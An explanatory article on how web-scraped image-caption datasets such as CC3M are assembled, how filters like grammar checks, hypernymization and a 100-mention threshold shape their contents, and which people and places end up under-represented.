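# Web-scraped image-caption datasets such as CC3M: where the data comes from, whom it leaves out, and how that affects models

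## How web pages become training data, and who is missing from them

An image-caption corpus is a large collection of images, each paired with a short text. Engineers use such corpora to train models that link pictures and language, such as those that describe a photograph, find one from a typed query, or sort images into categories. Programs collect the images from web pages along with their existing text, which was rarely written for training models, and other programs discard most of the pairs. Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, which Google published in 2018, is an early and widely used example with about 3.3 million pairs. Google's CC12M followed in 2021 with about 12.4 million, and the open LAION collections run into the billions.

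A corpus made this way contains what people with websites chose to photograph and describe. Many people are missing from it, for different reasons. Some publish nothing because they don't have a phone. A corpus that accepts only English captions also leaves out people who post pictures every day with captions in another language, such as Bengali.

### Alt text and scraping

The captions in CC3M come from alt text, the description that a web page's author can attach to an image in the page's code. In HTML, the language of web pages, it looks like this:

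`<img src="market.jpg" alt="Women selling dried fish at a lakeside market">`

Most visitors to a web page never see the descriptions attached to its images. Screen readers read them aloud to blind people, and browsers display them when an image fails to load. People building a dataset can use these descriptions as labels instead of writing their own.

Gathering these labels is called scraping. A program called a crawler downloads a page, follows its links, and repeats the process on each new page. Another program searches the stored code for image tags and records each image's address and alt text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a huge archive of crawled pages, and LAION was built from that archive.

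Good alt text is scarcer than the size of the web suggests. Sharma and Soricut (2018) wrote in *Conceptual Captions*, which announced CC3M, that human-curated alt text exists for "only a very small fraction of web images". Figures from WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University that scans a million home pages every year, look much better. WebAIM (2019) found no alt text on 33.6% of images, or about 12.3 images per home page. By 2024 the share had fallen to 21.6%, but home pages had more images, so the average page still had 12 without alt text. The 2026 scan counted 66.6 images per page, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), and more than a quarter had alt text that was missing, repetitive or questionable (such as "image", "graphic" or a file name).

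Both accounts can be right. WebAIM does not count an empty description as missing, because web authors are supposed to leave it empty for decorative images. Its automatic scan also cannot tell a careful sentence from a product code or a string of search keywords, and only something close to the sentence is useful for training a model. The yield of CC3M is a better guide to how much is usable. Sharma and Soricut started from roughly a billion English pages with over 5 billion candidate images, and kept about one image in 1,500. Their filters were deliberately strict, so that ratio understates the supply, but the raw material was still far from clean.

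### How a model learns from the pairs

A captioning model takes an image and produces a sentence one word at a time. In training, it receives the market photograph, and at each position in the caption it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the page's author wrote more probable.

Google built CC3M to train image-captioning models. Sharma and Soricut trained some models on it and others on MS-COCO, a set of 120,000 images, each with five captions written by human annotators. They then ran both kinds of model on a third set, Flickr30K, and asked three people to rate each caption. The models trained on CC3M did better, and Sharma and Soricut concluded that the corpus helps models perform well "on a wide variety of images". But Flickr30K consists of photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr,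 so the test could not measure how well the models caption images of the surroundings of people who upload nothing.

Much of the later work uses contrastive training, which OpenAI's model CLIP made popular in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list is a point in the same space, and the closer an image's point is to a text's point, the better the predicted match.

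Suppose a training batch holds three pairs: the fish market, a dog on a beach and a bowl of noodles, each with its caption. At some early stage the market photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with the dog caption and 0.1 with the noodle caption. The procedure converts these into the probability that the model would pick the right caption for image $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

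Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how much small differences in similarity count. With $\tau = 0.1$, the right caption gets a probability of 67%, the dog 24% and the noodles 9%. The penalty is $-\ln p_i$, about 0.41. Training reduces it by moving the photograph towards its own caption and away from the other two. If the correct similarity rises to 0.5 and the others don't change, the probability becomes 94% and the penalty falls to 0.07. The same calculation also compares each caption with all the images. CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs.

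The model therefore learns what a word like "market" means only from the images that appeared with it and the images that appeared with other words, without being given a definition.

After training, CLIP can sort images into categories without any labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a stove" and "a photo of a campfire", and the model picks the sentence that best matches the image. Because the user supplies no labelled examples, an unusual-looking stove has to resemble the stoves that web authors happened to describe in order to be classified correctly.

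CC3M is now tiny by industrial standards, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still train on it. With only three million pairs, a university group can train a CLIP-style model from scratch on modest hardware, so researchers use CC3M to test new training methods and ways of cleaning or rewriting captions. Training for LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts images, also used about 595,000 CC3M pairs in 2023 to connect its image network to its language model. Experiments on CC3M are good for isolating causes, but the effects they find may be larger or smaller in a commercial model trained on a thousand times more data.

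### From a person's life to a training pair

For some part of a person's life to end up in CC3M, all of the following had to happen:

1. Someone had a camera and an internet connection.
2. That person put a picture on a public web page.
3. The page's author wrote alt text describing the picture.
4. The page and its alt text were in English.
5. A crawler reached the page.
6. The pair passed the automatic filters.

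A woman who sells dried fish on the Tanzanian shore of Lake Victoria could be missing from CC3M for several reasons. She may have no phone, or she may send pictures of her stock to customers over WhatsApp, which crawlers cannot access. If a cousin builds her a website, its images may have no alt text, or alt text in Swahili, while CC3M includes only English captions. Even if the alt text is in English, the crawler may miss the site because few others link to it. If the site is crawled, its images may still be filtered out, because CC3M required some overlap between a caption and an image classifier's labels, and the classifier may not recognize the fish.

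Meanwhile, a visiting photographer takes her picture and uploads it to a stock agency as "woman selling fish at an African market". That image and caption have a good chance of passing the dataset's filters. If they do, she is represented in the dataset by a picture and words she didn't choose and may never learn about.

The phrase "offline communities" tends to blur together people with no internet access and people who have access but publish little or nothing that a crawler can find. A cheaper handset might help someone without access, but it would do nothing for someone who already posts captions in Swahili. Neither group is necessarily absent from the pictures, since outsiders photograph both. One of the four images Sharma and Soricut used to illustrate their corpus is credited to "ResoluteSupportMedia", the name under which the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan published its photographs.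 A single example can't establish how common such pictures are, but it does show that a place can enter a dataset through photographs published by outsiders.

### Who has no access

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that counts internet users, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, are online in 2026 and that 2 billion are not (ITU, 2026). Regional figures are in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025), from the previous edition of these statistics.

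| Group | Share online | ITU edition |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | 2026 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 2026 |
| Urban residents | 82% | 2026 |
| Rural residents | 63% | 2026 |
| Men | 79% | 2026 |
| Women | 74% | 2026 |
| Europe, the Americas, Commonwealth of Independent States | 88–93% | 2025 |
| Asia-Pacific | 77% | 2025 |
| Arab States | 70% | 2025 |
| Africa | 36% | 2025 |

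The two editions don't establish a trend, because ITU revises its figures for earlier years as better data arrive. The share of people online in low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the next one, but revisions probably account for much of that increase. The broad pattern is fairly stable. In the 2025 edition, ITU estimated that 96% of offline people lived in low- and middle-income countries.

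The largest gap in the table is by income, at 61 percentage points. Africa is more than 50 points below Europe and the Americas, while the gap between men and women is 5 points. If a corpus shows far more men than women, a five-point global gap in access cannot account for much of the difference, so the cause must lie in who gets photographed and how people caption the photos. The gender gap is wider in poorer countries. *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), from the mobile network operators' trade association GSMA, finds that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. The disadvantages also fall on the same people. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) describes those who are digitally excluded as more likely to be poor, rural, female, disabled and less educated.

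In its press release on the 2026 edition of that report, GSMA (2026) counts 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet, a much larger figure than ITU's. The two differ mostly because ITU counts anyone who has used the internet recently from any place or device, while the GSMA counts people who use mobile internet on a device of their own. Phone sharing explains about half of the difference. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, an Indiantelevision.com report on the GSMA's 2025 figures, puts the number of people who go online that way at 710 million. Fixed connections and differences in method presumably make up much of the rest. The GSMA's definition may be more useful for studying who publishes photographs, because it is hard to run a website from a borrowed phone.

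Of the GSMA's 3.4 billion people, 3.1 billion live within reach of a mobile broadband network. The biggest barrier is the price of a handset. At the end of 2025, an entry-level one cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Across Africa, networks cover 92% of the population, but 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026), which reports on another GSMA study. That study also lists a lack of relevant local content among the barriers. This suggests a loop in which the few people online produce little local material, which gives their neighbours less reason to join them. The GSMA's figures do not show how strong this loop is.

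The figures above describe 2025 and 2026. CC3M dates from 2018, when only about half the world was online, so today's figures understate how many people lacked access when Google assembled it.

### Online, and still missing

ITU counts someone as online even if they have only watched one video in the past three months. None of these surveys measures how many people publish photographs on open web pages, with or without descriptions. This gap is the weakest point in any argument from internet access to what a corpus contains. The available evidence is indirect. ITU reports that mobile subscribers in low-income countries use an average of 3.4 GB of data a month, compared with 20 GB in high-income countries. In the least developed countries, a basic data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target. People who ration data probably upload fewer pictures, though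 that is an inference from prices and traffic.

English was the content language of 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Around 16% of the world's people speak it, by the estimate in the Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* Spanish comes next with 6.0% of websites. Chinese has 1.3%, Arabic 0.6% and Bengali 0.1%. Slovak has some five million speakers and Bengali well over 200 million, yet Slovak's share of websites is four times Bengali's. Hindi and Swahili are not on W3Techs' list. W3Techs counts each website equally, however many pages it has, so the shares of images could be rather different.

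The exact shares hardly matter for CC3M because Google took only English pages. A family in Chengdu with internet access and a captioned photo blog in Chinese contributed nothing to the dataset, just like a family with no electricity. ITU's figures on internet access don't reflect this exclusion.

ITU counts people, W3Techs counts websites and WebAIM counts images on home pages, so multiplying their figures together would not give the share of humanity that CC3M leaves out. The groups left out at each step also overlap, since someone who lacks a phone is more likely than average to speak a language with few websites.

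### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" in this field can refer to several different faults, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

**Too few examples** is a fault of the corpus in which some people, places or objects appear rarely or never, compared with their share of the world's population or another benchmark the researcher chooses. To establish it, researchers need to count examples and have some way of identifying who or what an image shows.

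**Skewed associations** arise when a dataset disproportionately pairs a group of people with certain settings or captions. For example, a corpus could hold a hundred thousand pictures of Tanzanian women and show nearly all of them carrying loads or queueing for aid. Researchers would miss this problem if they only counted the pictures, but could find it by comparing the captions and settings that go with different groups. A model trained on the data can learn the same associations and represent images of one group as closer to certain words.

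**Unequal model accuracy** is a property of the trained model, which may, for example, recognise stoves more reliably in one country's kitchens than in another's. Researchers measure it by running the model on labelled test images and scoring each group separately.

Having too few training examples of a group may often explain why a model is less accurate for that group. But a model can also do worse because the group's test photographs are darker, because the object varies more from house to house, or because the English category name fits the object badly. Determining whether the training data is responsible requires changing it, holding everything else fixed, retraining the model and checking whether the accuracy gap changes.

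## How CC3M was built and what its filters remove

Google used programs to assemble CC3M and released the 3.3 million training pairs without checking them by hand. Sharma and Soricut wanted captions with "a balance of cleanliness, informativeness, fluency, and learnability". The programs never estimate where a photograph comes from, who took it or who appears in it, so they can't correct an imbalance between countries or groups of people, and some of their rules probably make such imbalances worse.

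### Size, shape and format

The first filters use only the image files. They keep JPEGs that are more than 400 pixels on each side, with the longer side no more than twice the shorter, and discard any that trigger a pornography or profanity detector. This stage removes more than 65% of the 5 billion candidates.

Most of the images removed are presumably buttons, logos, banners and thumbnails, which would teach a captioning model very little. But a good photograph of 640 by 360 pixels fails too. A village school that shrinks its pictures to load over a slow connection could have all of them removed at this step. We can only guess whether this happens more often in poor countries, because Sharma and Soricut published no breakdown of the images they rejected. They also gave no error rates for the adult-content detectors and described no cap on the number of images from a single website.

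### A test of written English

The text filters are much harsher, and only about 3% of the candidates that reach them get through. Google's language software labels each word of the alt text with its part of speech and scores the sentiment of the whole. To stay in, an alt text has to meet these conditions:

- It contains a noun, a preposition and a determiner (a word such as "a", "the" or "this"), and nouns don't make up too much of it.
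- Its first word has a capital letter, but not too many of the others do.
- It repeats few words.
- Every word in it appears at least five times in the English Wikipedia.
- Its sentiment is neither very positive nor very negative, and it sets off no detector for pornography or profanity.

These rules remove hashtags, file names and strings of search keywords, but also some good descriptions. "Women selling dried fish at a lakeside market" passes, but without the "a" it has no determiner and the pair is removed. Swahili, Hindi and Chinese have no articles, and people who grew up speaking them often leave articles out when they write English. The rule probably removes more of their captions than of native speakers' captions, though native speakers also write plenty of clipped alt text. Sharma and Soricut show "Ferrari dice" as one of the rejected captions.

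These rules favor newspapers and picture agencies, which pay people to write full sentences. If an alt text ends in "stock photo", as agency captions often do, the program removes those words and keeps the rest. If it begins or ends with "profile photo" or "embedded image permalink", which Twitter used as an automatic description for pictures in tweets, the program discards the pair. There is a good reason to treat them differently, since "embedded image permalink" doesn't describe the picture, but discarding these pairs excludes many people's own pictures.

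The Wikipedia rule discards a whole caption if even one of its words appears fewer than five times in the English Wikipedia. The names of well-known dishes and garments should easily appear that often, but the name of a small village or a local name for a fish might not. Sharma and Soricut give the size of the accepted vocabulary as a billion words, which makes it hard to tell how strict the rule was in practice. The figure looks like a mistake, because a billion different words appearing five times each would make 5 billion words of text, and the English Wikipedia was smaller than that in 2018.

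The sentiment rule used scores from Google's Cloud Natural Language service. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that the service rated "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative, and statements about being homosexual as negative. Google apologised and promised a correction. If the scores were still skewed when Google built CC3M, the filter could have removed captions about Jewish or gay people more often than similar captions about others. There is no direct evidence that it did. Sharma and Soricut don't give their cut-offs, a slightly negative score may not have been enough to reject a caption, and few captions look like the first-person statements that Motherboard tested.

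### Matching the caption to the picture

The earlier filters check the image and the text separately, and the next one compares them. Google's image classifier usually gives each picture between 5 and 20 labels from a list of roughly 100,000. The filter discards a pair if no word in the caption matches any of the picture's labels, allowing for different endings such as "dog" and "dogs". It removes about 60% of the pairs it checks. In an example from Sharma and Soricut, the alt text "The meaning of life" fails because its words match nothing in the picture.

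A caption passes the filter if just one of its words matches an image label. "A woman cooking ugali in a pot" would pass if the classifier detected a woman or a pot, even if it had no label for ugali, a stiff maize porridge common in East Africa. But suppose a Tanzanian food blog captions a photograph "A mama lishe with a sufuria of ugali". A mama lishe is a woman who runs a street-food stall, and a sufuria is a cooking pot. The classifier might correctly label the photograph "woman", "pot" and "food", but the pair would still fail because the filter compares words rather than meanings. A tourist's caption for the same scene would be more likely to pass because it would probably use words that match the labels.

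The released files are not enough to measure how often this happened. Google later published machine labels for about 2 million of the training images, but not for the images it rejected. LAION and DataComp replaced this word matching with CLIP filtering, which *Who's in and who's out* (2024) examines.

### "Italian cuisine" becomes "cuisine"

Most of the captions that get this far contain names. In the next step, called hypernymization, software looks up the names of people, places and organisations in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about such things, and replaces each name with the general term it finds there. The software also deletes dates, numbers, proper nouns that modify another noun, and phrases such as "in Los Angeles". About 20% of the pairs drop out because the remaining text is too short or no longer makes sense.

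The examples below come from the ACL paper and from Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions*, the dataset's web page.

| Original alt text | Caption in CC3M |
|---|---|
| "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" | "Crowd at a concert" |
| "Italian cuisine" | "cuisine" |
| "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" | "actor on the red carpet" |
| "Two sculptures by artist Duncan McKellar adorn trees …" | "sculptures by person adorn trees …" |

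Unlike the filters, this step removes words from the caption but keeps the image. One of the paper's examples is a photograph from November 2005 of a Pakistani worker clearing debris from the Taj Mahal Hotel in Balakot, a town that an earthquake had destroyed the month before. In CC3M the caption reads "a worker helps to clear the debris". Similarly, "Woman selling fish at an African market" would become something like "woman selling fish at a market".

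A search of the captions for "Pakistan" will therefore miss the photograph of the man in Balakot. If most of the corpus's photographs from Pakistan showed disasters, a researcher could hardly tell from the captions. A model could still learn to associate the streets and clothes in those photographs with words like "debris", even without the country's name.

The rewriting also introduces errors. In a caption about a Justin Timberlake concert in Franklin, Tennessee, the software replaced the place name with "a city" instead of deleting it. Another caption, in the files that Sharma and Soricut released, reads "us state speaks during a demonstration thursday". The software presumably mislabeled a speaker's name as a state, and it also failed to delete the day.

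How much of a person's description survives seems to depend on fame. Harrison Ford became an "actor", while Duncan McKellar, whom the alt text called an artist, became a "person", probably because Google's Knowledge Graph had a detailed entry for Ford but not for McKellar. Nebbia and Kovashka (2023), in *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*, built a similar system on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They considered relying on a database a weakness, because it has to contain every name and stay up to date. Their system deletes any name it can't find. If the Knowledge Graph covered American singers better than Tanzanian ones, the Tanzanians would have become "person" more often, but there are no published figures on this.

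Sharma and Soricut removed names because a model can't learn most of them from pixels. A photograph of a concert crowd, for example, may not show that the concert is in Los Angeles. Google adds that even when the name can be identified from the picture, a model has great difficulty learning to recognise it and to write fluent descriptions at the same time. Sharma and Soricut also trained a model without hypernymization, leaving the names in the alt text. It captioned a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards.

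Nebbia and Kovashka add two arguments for replacing names with general words. Most names are too rare for a model to connect them with anything, but it can learn from a more general word. Place names can also teach false connections. If photos with "Los Angeles" in their captions happen to show boats, a model may associate the city with boats. By the same logic, removing "Africa" from captions stops a model from associating the word with whatever visiting photographers chose to shoot there.

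This reasoning is convincing for Harrison Ford and Los Angeles but much weaker for "Italian cuisine". Spaghetti looks very different from injera, and a model could learn the difference if the captions mentioned it. The software deletes "Italian" on grammatical grounds, without checking whether the picture shows anything Italian. Sharma and Soricut suggested handling names and places as a separate task, using information such as GPS coordinates, but the files they released contain only each image's rewritten caption and web address.

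Google's later work also casts some doubt on how much names in captions hurt training. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) kept place and brand names in CC12M's captions and masked only the names of people. Models trained on a random quarter of CC12M, about 3.1 million pairs and nearly the size of CC3M, performed similarly to models trained on CC3M, both at captioning unfamiliar kinds of objects and at finding a photograph from its description. Keeping the names did no obvious harm, but CC12M also has looser filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names.

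Sharma and Soricut checked the quality of their captions by showing raters about 4,000 image-caption pairs, with three raters per pair. At least two of the three approved the caption in 90.3% of the pairs. The raters used common sense to judge whether a caption suited its picture. By that standard "a worker helps to clear the debris" is a good caption, so the check couldn't detect whether a mention of a place or culture had been removed.

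### The threshold of 100 mentions

The last step removes pairs whose captions mention rare things. The programs group the people and objects in the captions into types, such as "actor", "dog" or "neighborhood", and count how often each type occurs. A pair stays only if every type detected in its caption has more than 100 mentions. About 55% of the pairs pass, and around 16,000 types remain.

This filter, too, is meant to make the captions learnable, since a model can't learn much from a handful of examples. But the programs count mentions only in English alt text that has passed every earlier filter, which is a poor guide to how common something is in the world. If 90 of the surviving captions mentioned one kind of fishing boat and 110 mentioned another, CC3M would keep the 110 and lose the 90, along with the people and the shoreline in those photographs. There is no upper limit, so "person"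 and "actor" can appear any number of times.

It isn't clear that 100 examples is a sensible cutoff. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often concepts occur in several training sets, including CC3M and CC12M, with how well CLIP models handled them. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 to 100 examples helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. By that pattern, a model should handle a concept with 90 examples almost as well as one with 110.

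Google has given contradictory accounts of what the threshold did. In their September 2018 announcement, Sharma and Soricut listed "baguette", "bridle", "deadline", "ministry" and "funnel" as less frequent concepts that they had retained. The dataset's web page lists the same five words as concepts that Google dropped. The current version of the web page is more recent, since it cites a 2020 paper, but that doesn't make it more reliable. The ACL paper doesn't mention any of the five words. Counting them in the released captions would probably show which account is right.

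Some rare words survive the 100-mention threshold. Changpinyo and colleagues found only 61 mentions of "durian" and 50 of "quiche" in CC3M. The threshold applies to the types that the software detects, and the training captions contain 51,201 different words, three times the number of types. The software may have missed "durian" and "quiche" or filed them under a broader type such as "food". Sharma and Soricut's claim that every type is "guaranteed to be well represented" therefore doesn't extend to every word in the captions.

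### Where the other pairs went

Google's dataset page gives pass rates for every stage except the last. Together they leave far too many pairs:

$$5\text{ billion} \times 0.35 \times 0.03 \times 0.40 \times 0.80 = 16.8\text{ million}$$

Google released about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, a fifth of that number. The ACL paper gives the missing rate for the 100-mention threshold, which explains part of the difference.

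| Stage | Share kept | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate images | | 5 billion |
| Image filters | 35% | 1.75 billion |
| Text filters | 3% | 52.5 million |
| Match between caption and image labels | 40% | 21 million |
| Hypernymization | 80% | 16.8 million |
| Threshold of 100 mentions | 55% | 9.2 million |
| Released in 2018, all splits | | 3.4 million |

That still leaves nearly three times too many pairs. Sharma and Soricut also state in the ACL paper that only 0.2% of the original candidates pass the image filters, the text filters and the matching. Multiplying the rates for those three stages gives 0.42%, so the paper's figures are inconsistent. Using 0.2% narrows the gap, leaving 10 million pairs after matching and 4.4 million after the last two steps. Rounding can account for the rest, because 0.2% could be rounded from as little as 0.15%, which would give 3.3 million.

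So the overall figure fits the released corpus, and at least one of the stage rates is off. It is probably the first, since "more than 65%" sets no upper limit. The stage rates would match the overall figure if the image filters removed about 87% of the candidates, though "more than 65%" would be an odd way to describe 87%. An unreported step, such as the removal of duplicates, could also explain the gap. A change of version can't explain it, because version 1.1 removed examples only from the validation and test sets, about 22,500 in all, according to Google's *User FAQ*.

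Whatever the exact numbers are, the text filters remove the largest share of candidates. They keep about one in 33, while the image filters keep about one in three by the published rate. Much of the selection in CC3M therefore depends on how someone wrote a description rather than on what the picture shows. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, used the same basic method with minimal filtering and collected 1.8 billion English pairs, more than 500 times as many as CC3M. They gathered their pages later, and many of their captions are junk, such as "thumbnail for version as of 21". Even so, the English web clearly had far more images with descriptions than CC3M's filters kept.

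### What came back in CC12M

CC12M offers a rough test of what the rules removed, because Google built it with a similar pipeline but relaxed some of them. Changpinyo and colleagues raised the maximum ratio of an image's longer side to its shorter side from 2 to 2.5. They dropped the requirement for a preposition and the rules on capital letters and word variety, and accepted alt text of 3 to 256 words. They also stopped hypernymizing, except for replacing people's names with a placeholder, which affected about a quarter of the captions. They kept other rules, including the minimum image size, the requirement for a noun and a determiner, and the matching of captions to image labels, and tightened the rule on rare words by raising the minimum number of appearances from 5 to 20.

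One of their sample captions is "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen". The caption is accurate, but CC3M would have rejected it because it contains no preposition. Another is a string of hashtags and keywords that starts with "#jellyfish #blue #ocean #pretty". CC3M would have rejected that one because it has no prepositions and many nouns. It seems to have met CC12M's requirement for a determiner only because of the "The" in the name of a podcast it mentions, *The Adventure Zone*.

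The looser rules let in more noise. Two annotators rated 100 of the new pairs and judged 76.6% of the captions a good fit or better, while CC3M's raters had approved 90.3%. The two checks used different scales, so the difference is approximate.

Changpinyo and colleagues also counted selected words in both corpora. CC12M has 7.3 times as many words as CC3M, so a word can appear more often in it without making up a larger share of the text. CC3M's 3.32 million training captions average 10.3 words, for a total of about 34 million, and CC12M's 12.4 million captions average 20.2 words, for a total of about 251 million. "Jellyfish" appears 456 times in CC3M and 2,901 times in CC12M, a 6.4-fold increase, so its share of the text hardly changed.

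The pattern was very different for other words. The last column of this table is CC12M's count divided by 7.3, or roughly the count we would expect in CC3M if the word were equally common in both datasets.

| Word | Mentions in CC3M | Mentions in CC12M | Expected in CC3M at CC12M's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| jellyfish | 456 | 2,901 | 395 |
| durian | 61 | 552 | 75 |
| quiche | 50 | 1,109 | 151 |
| sumo | 1 | 661 | 90 |
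| mehndi | 3 | 9,218 | 1,255 |
| pokemon | 1 | 8,615 | 1,173 |
| chevrolet | 1 | 12,181 | 1,659 |
| zanzibar | 0 | 1,138 | 155 |

Chance can't explain a gap like 155 to 0. Hypernymization almost certainly explains the gaps for "zanzibar" and "chevrolet", since one is a place and the other a brand. Changpinyo and colleagues also report that "france", "africa" and "toronto" never occur in CC3M's captions, although they can be very frequent in CC12M's.

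"Mehndi" is more puzzling because it's an ordinary noun for the henna patterns that many South Asian brides wear on their hands and feet. Perhaps the software took it for a name and deleted it from phrases like "Mehndi design", as it deleted "Italian". Or websites about mehndi may write alt text full of keywords, which CC3M's grammar rules reject, or the threshold of 100 mentions may have removed what was left. Google changed all of these rules together or didn't report on them separately, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The Wikipedia-style check for rare words can't be the main reason for the difference, because it became stricter in CC12M.

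Most of the missing words are names, or words that a program might classify as names. The filters didn't simply remove whatever was not Western. Chevrolet is American, and "quiche" lost more of its expected mentions than "durian", a Southeast Asian fruit. The effect is still uneven, because a caption that loses "Chevrolet" usually keeps "car", which describes the thing well enough for most purposes, while English has no equally familiar general word for mehndi.

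The comparison is also limited because Changpinyo and colleagues picked these words to illustrate CC12M's variety rather than at random. Google extracted CC12M in May 2020, about two years after CC3M came out, and some words had probably become more popular in between. For example, "keto", the diet, goes from 6 mentions in CC3M to 6,046 in CC12M. A long, keyword-heavy caption can also repeat a word, as the jellyfish caption does, so the 9,218 mentions of mehndi could come from considerably fewer images.

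How often everyday things appear in a dataset may depend less on its filters than on the web itself. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in several corpora, including CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M, and found that the frequencies were strongly correlated even though the filters differed a lot. The concepts come from standard test sets, with categories such as goldfish and brushing teeth, so the finding applies better to common objects than to local customs.

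These counts don't show how the pictures changed. CC3M might contain hundreds of photographs of hennaed hands with captions like "bride shows her hands", or of Zanzibar's beaches with captions like "boats on the beach". CC12M may mention Zanzibar 1,138 times because its looser filters admitted many new photographs of the island, or only because its captions kept the name. Udandarao and colleagues searched images and captions separately and found that a concept often appeared in one and not the other. Changpinyo and colleagues' brief check for bias relied on caption words and web domains, so it doesn't show how the pictures changed either.

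## What can be traced about CC3M's sources

CC3M comes with very little provenance, meaning a record of each picture's page, author, place, date and licence, and of any later changes. Researchers would need that record to tell who took the photographs and where, because word counts can't show it. Google distributes the training and validation sets as text files with two columns, one for the caption and one for the image's web address. The files have no column for the page where the crawler found the image, or for the author, country, date or licence. The file of machine labels adds only what a classifier detected in the picture.

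Some datasets keep much more information about each image than CC3M does. *LiT* (2021), a paper on training CLIP-style models, describes a Flickr collection of 99.2 million photos with camera details, timestamps, tags and locations. Flickr has these details because its users and their cameras supply them, whereas web pages seldom give a photo's location in a form a program can copy. However, Google's programs had the address of every page they took an image from, and the CC3M release omits it.

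### One row of the file

One caption in the files that Sharma and Soricut released reads "a woman walks her dog on the beach". The image is on a server of the picture agency Getty Images. Its address contains the caption almost word for word, followed by "on-october-21-2014-in-saltcoats", and ends with a picture number.

| An auditor's question | What the row offers |
|---|---|
| What does the picture show? | A woman, a dog and a beach, from the caption and labels |
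| Who distributed it? | Getty Images, from the address |
| When was it taken? | 21 October 2014, from the address |
| Where? | Saltcoats, presumably the Scottish seaside town, from the address |
| Who took it? | No answer, though the picture number might lead to one at Getty |
| On which page did Google find it? | No answer; other sites can display an image from Getty's server |
| What was the original alt text? | No answer, only the rewritten caption |
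| What licence covers it? | No answer |
| Who is the woman, and did she agree to this use? | No answer |

Google's terms for CC3M don't show how the images are licensed. *DialogCC* (2022), which reuses CC3M's images in a dataset of conversations, notes that Google allows any use of the corpus but that the images are under copyright.

The row also shows that the addresses can contain information that Google's software deleted from the captions. The address for "flag on top of a dome" identifies the flag as Turkmenistan's. The address for "gold jewelry for sale in a market" places the market in Deira, a district of Dubai, and the address for "actor attends the season premiere" names the actor. Searching the addresses for place names would therefore find some photographs that a search of the captions would miss.

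Image addresses would be a poor way to count countries, because the count would mostly show where the photo agencies' photographers had been. Agencies often put a whole description into the address, while other publishers may put in nothing useful. For example, a photograph of giraffes on the server of Archant, a British newspaper publisher, has the file name "image.jpg", and a caption about hedges comes with a shortened link containing only a seven-character code.

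### Which websites the images came from

Neither Google nor anyone else seems to have published a count of CC3M's source websites, although the URLs are public and a short program could group them by domain. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), a comparison of training sets for CLIP, lists CC12M's source as "Unspecified web pages", while it names Flickr, Common Crawl, Reddit, Wikipedia and Shutterstock as the sources of its other datasets.

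In a sample of 36 rows from CC3M, at least nine images have web addresses at Getty Images, Alamy or iStock, which all sell stock or news pictures. More of the images could come from agencies, because newspapers and blogs republish agency pictures from their own servers. Other addresses in the sample belong to the *Daily Mail*, a Yorkshire local paper, a car dealers' blog service and a site for sharing slides. The sample is far too small to estimate the agencies' share of the corpus, and it may not be random. It fits the earlier argument that CC3M's grammar rules favour organisations that pay people to write captions.

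The share of stock photos in other datasets can't tell us the share in CC3M, because it depends on how each dataset was collected and filtered. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, reports removing images whose addresses contained the name of a stock-photo provider. One Shutterstock server accounted for 225,389 images, or 0.19% of the collection. In DataComp, *Who's in and who's out* found that most of the 20 websites with the highest pass rates through the CLIP filter were shops or stock-photo sites. Filtering increases the share of images from a site with a high pass rate, though the site may still supply few images.

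Even a full count of CC3M's domains would need careful interpretation. One of the sample images comes from KTOO, a public broadcaster in Alaska, which stored it on an Amazon server. A program that grouped images by domain would count it under Amazon. Country endings can also mislead. An address ending in ".uk" suggests a British publisher, but the publisher may have bought the photograph from an agency that took it in Kenya.

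### Do 100,000 domains rule out severe bias?

Changpinyo and colleagues at Google checked the domains in CC12M and counted more than 100,000, of which more than 40,000 contributed over ten pairs each. They also looked at the words that appear alongside terms such as "black", "asian", "woman" and "old", and saw no large biases. They took these results as "a positive indication of no severe biases stemming from particular domains or communities". But they called the study preliminary and warned in an appendix that unwanted biases could remain.

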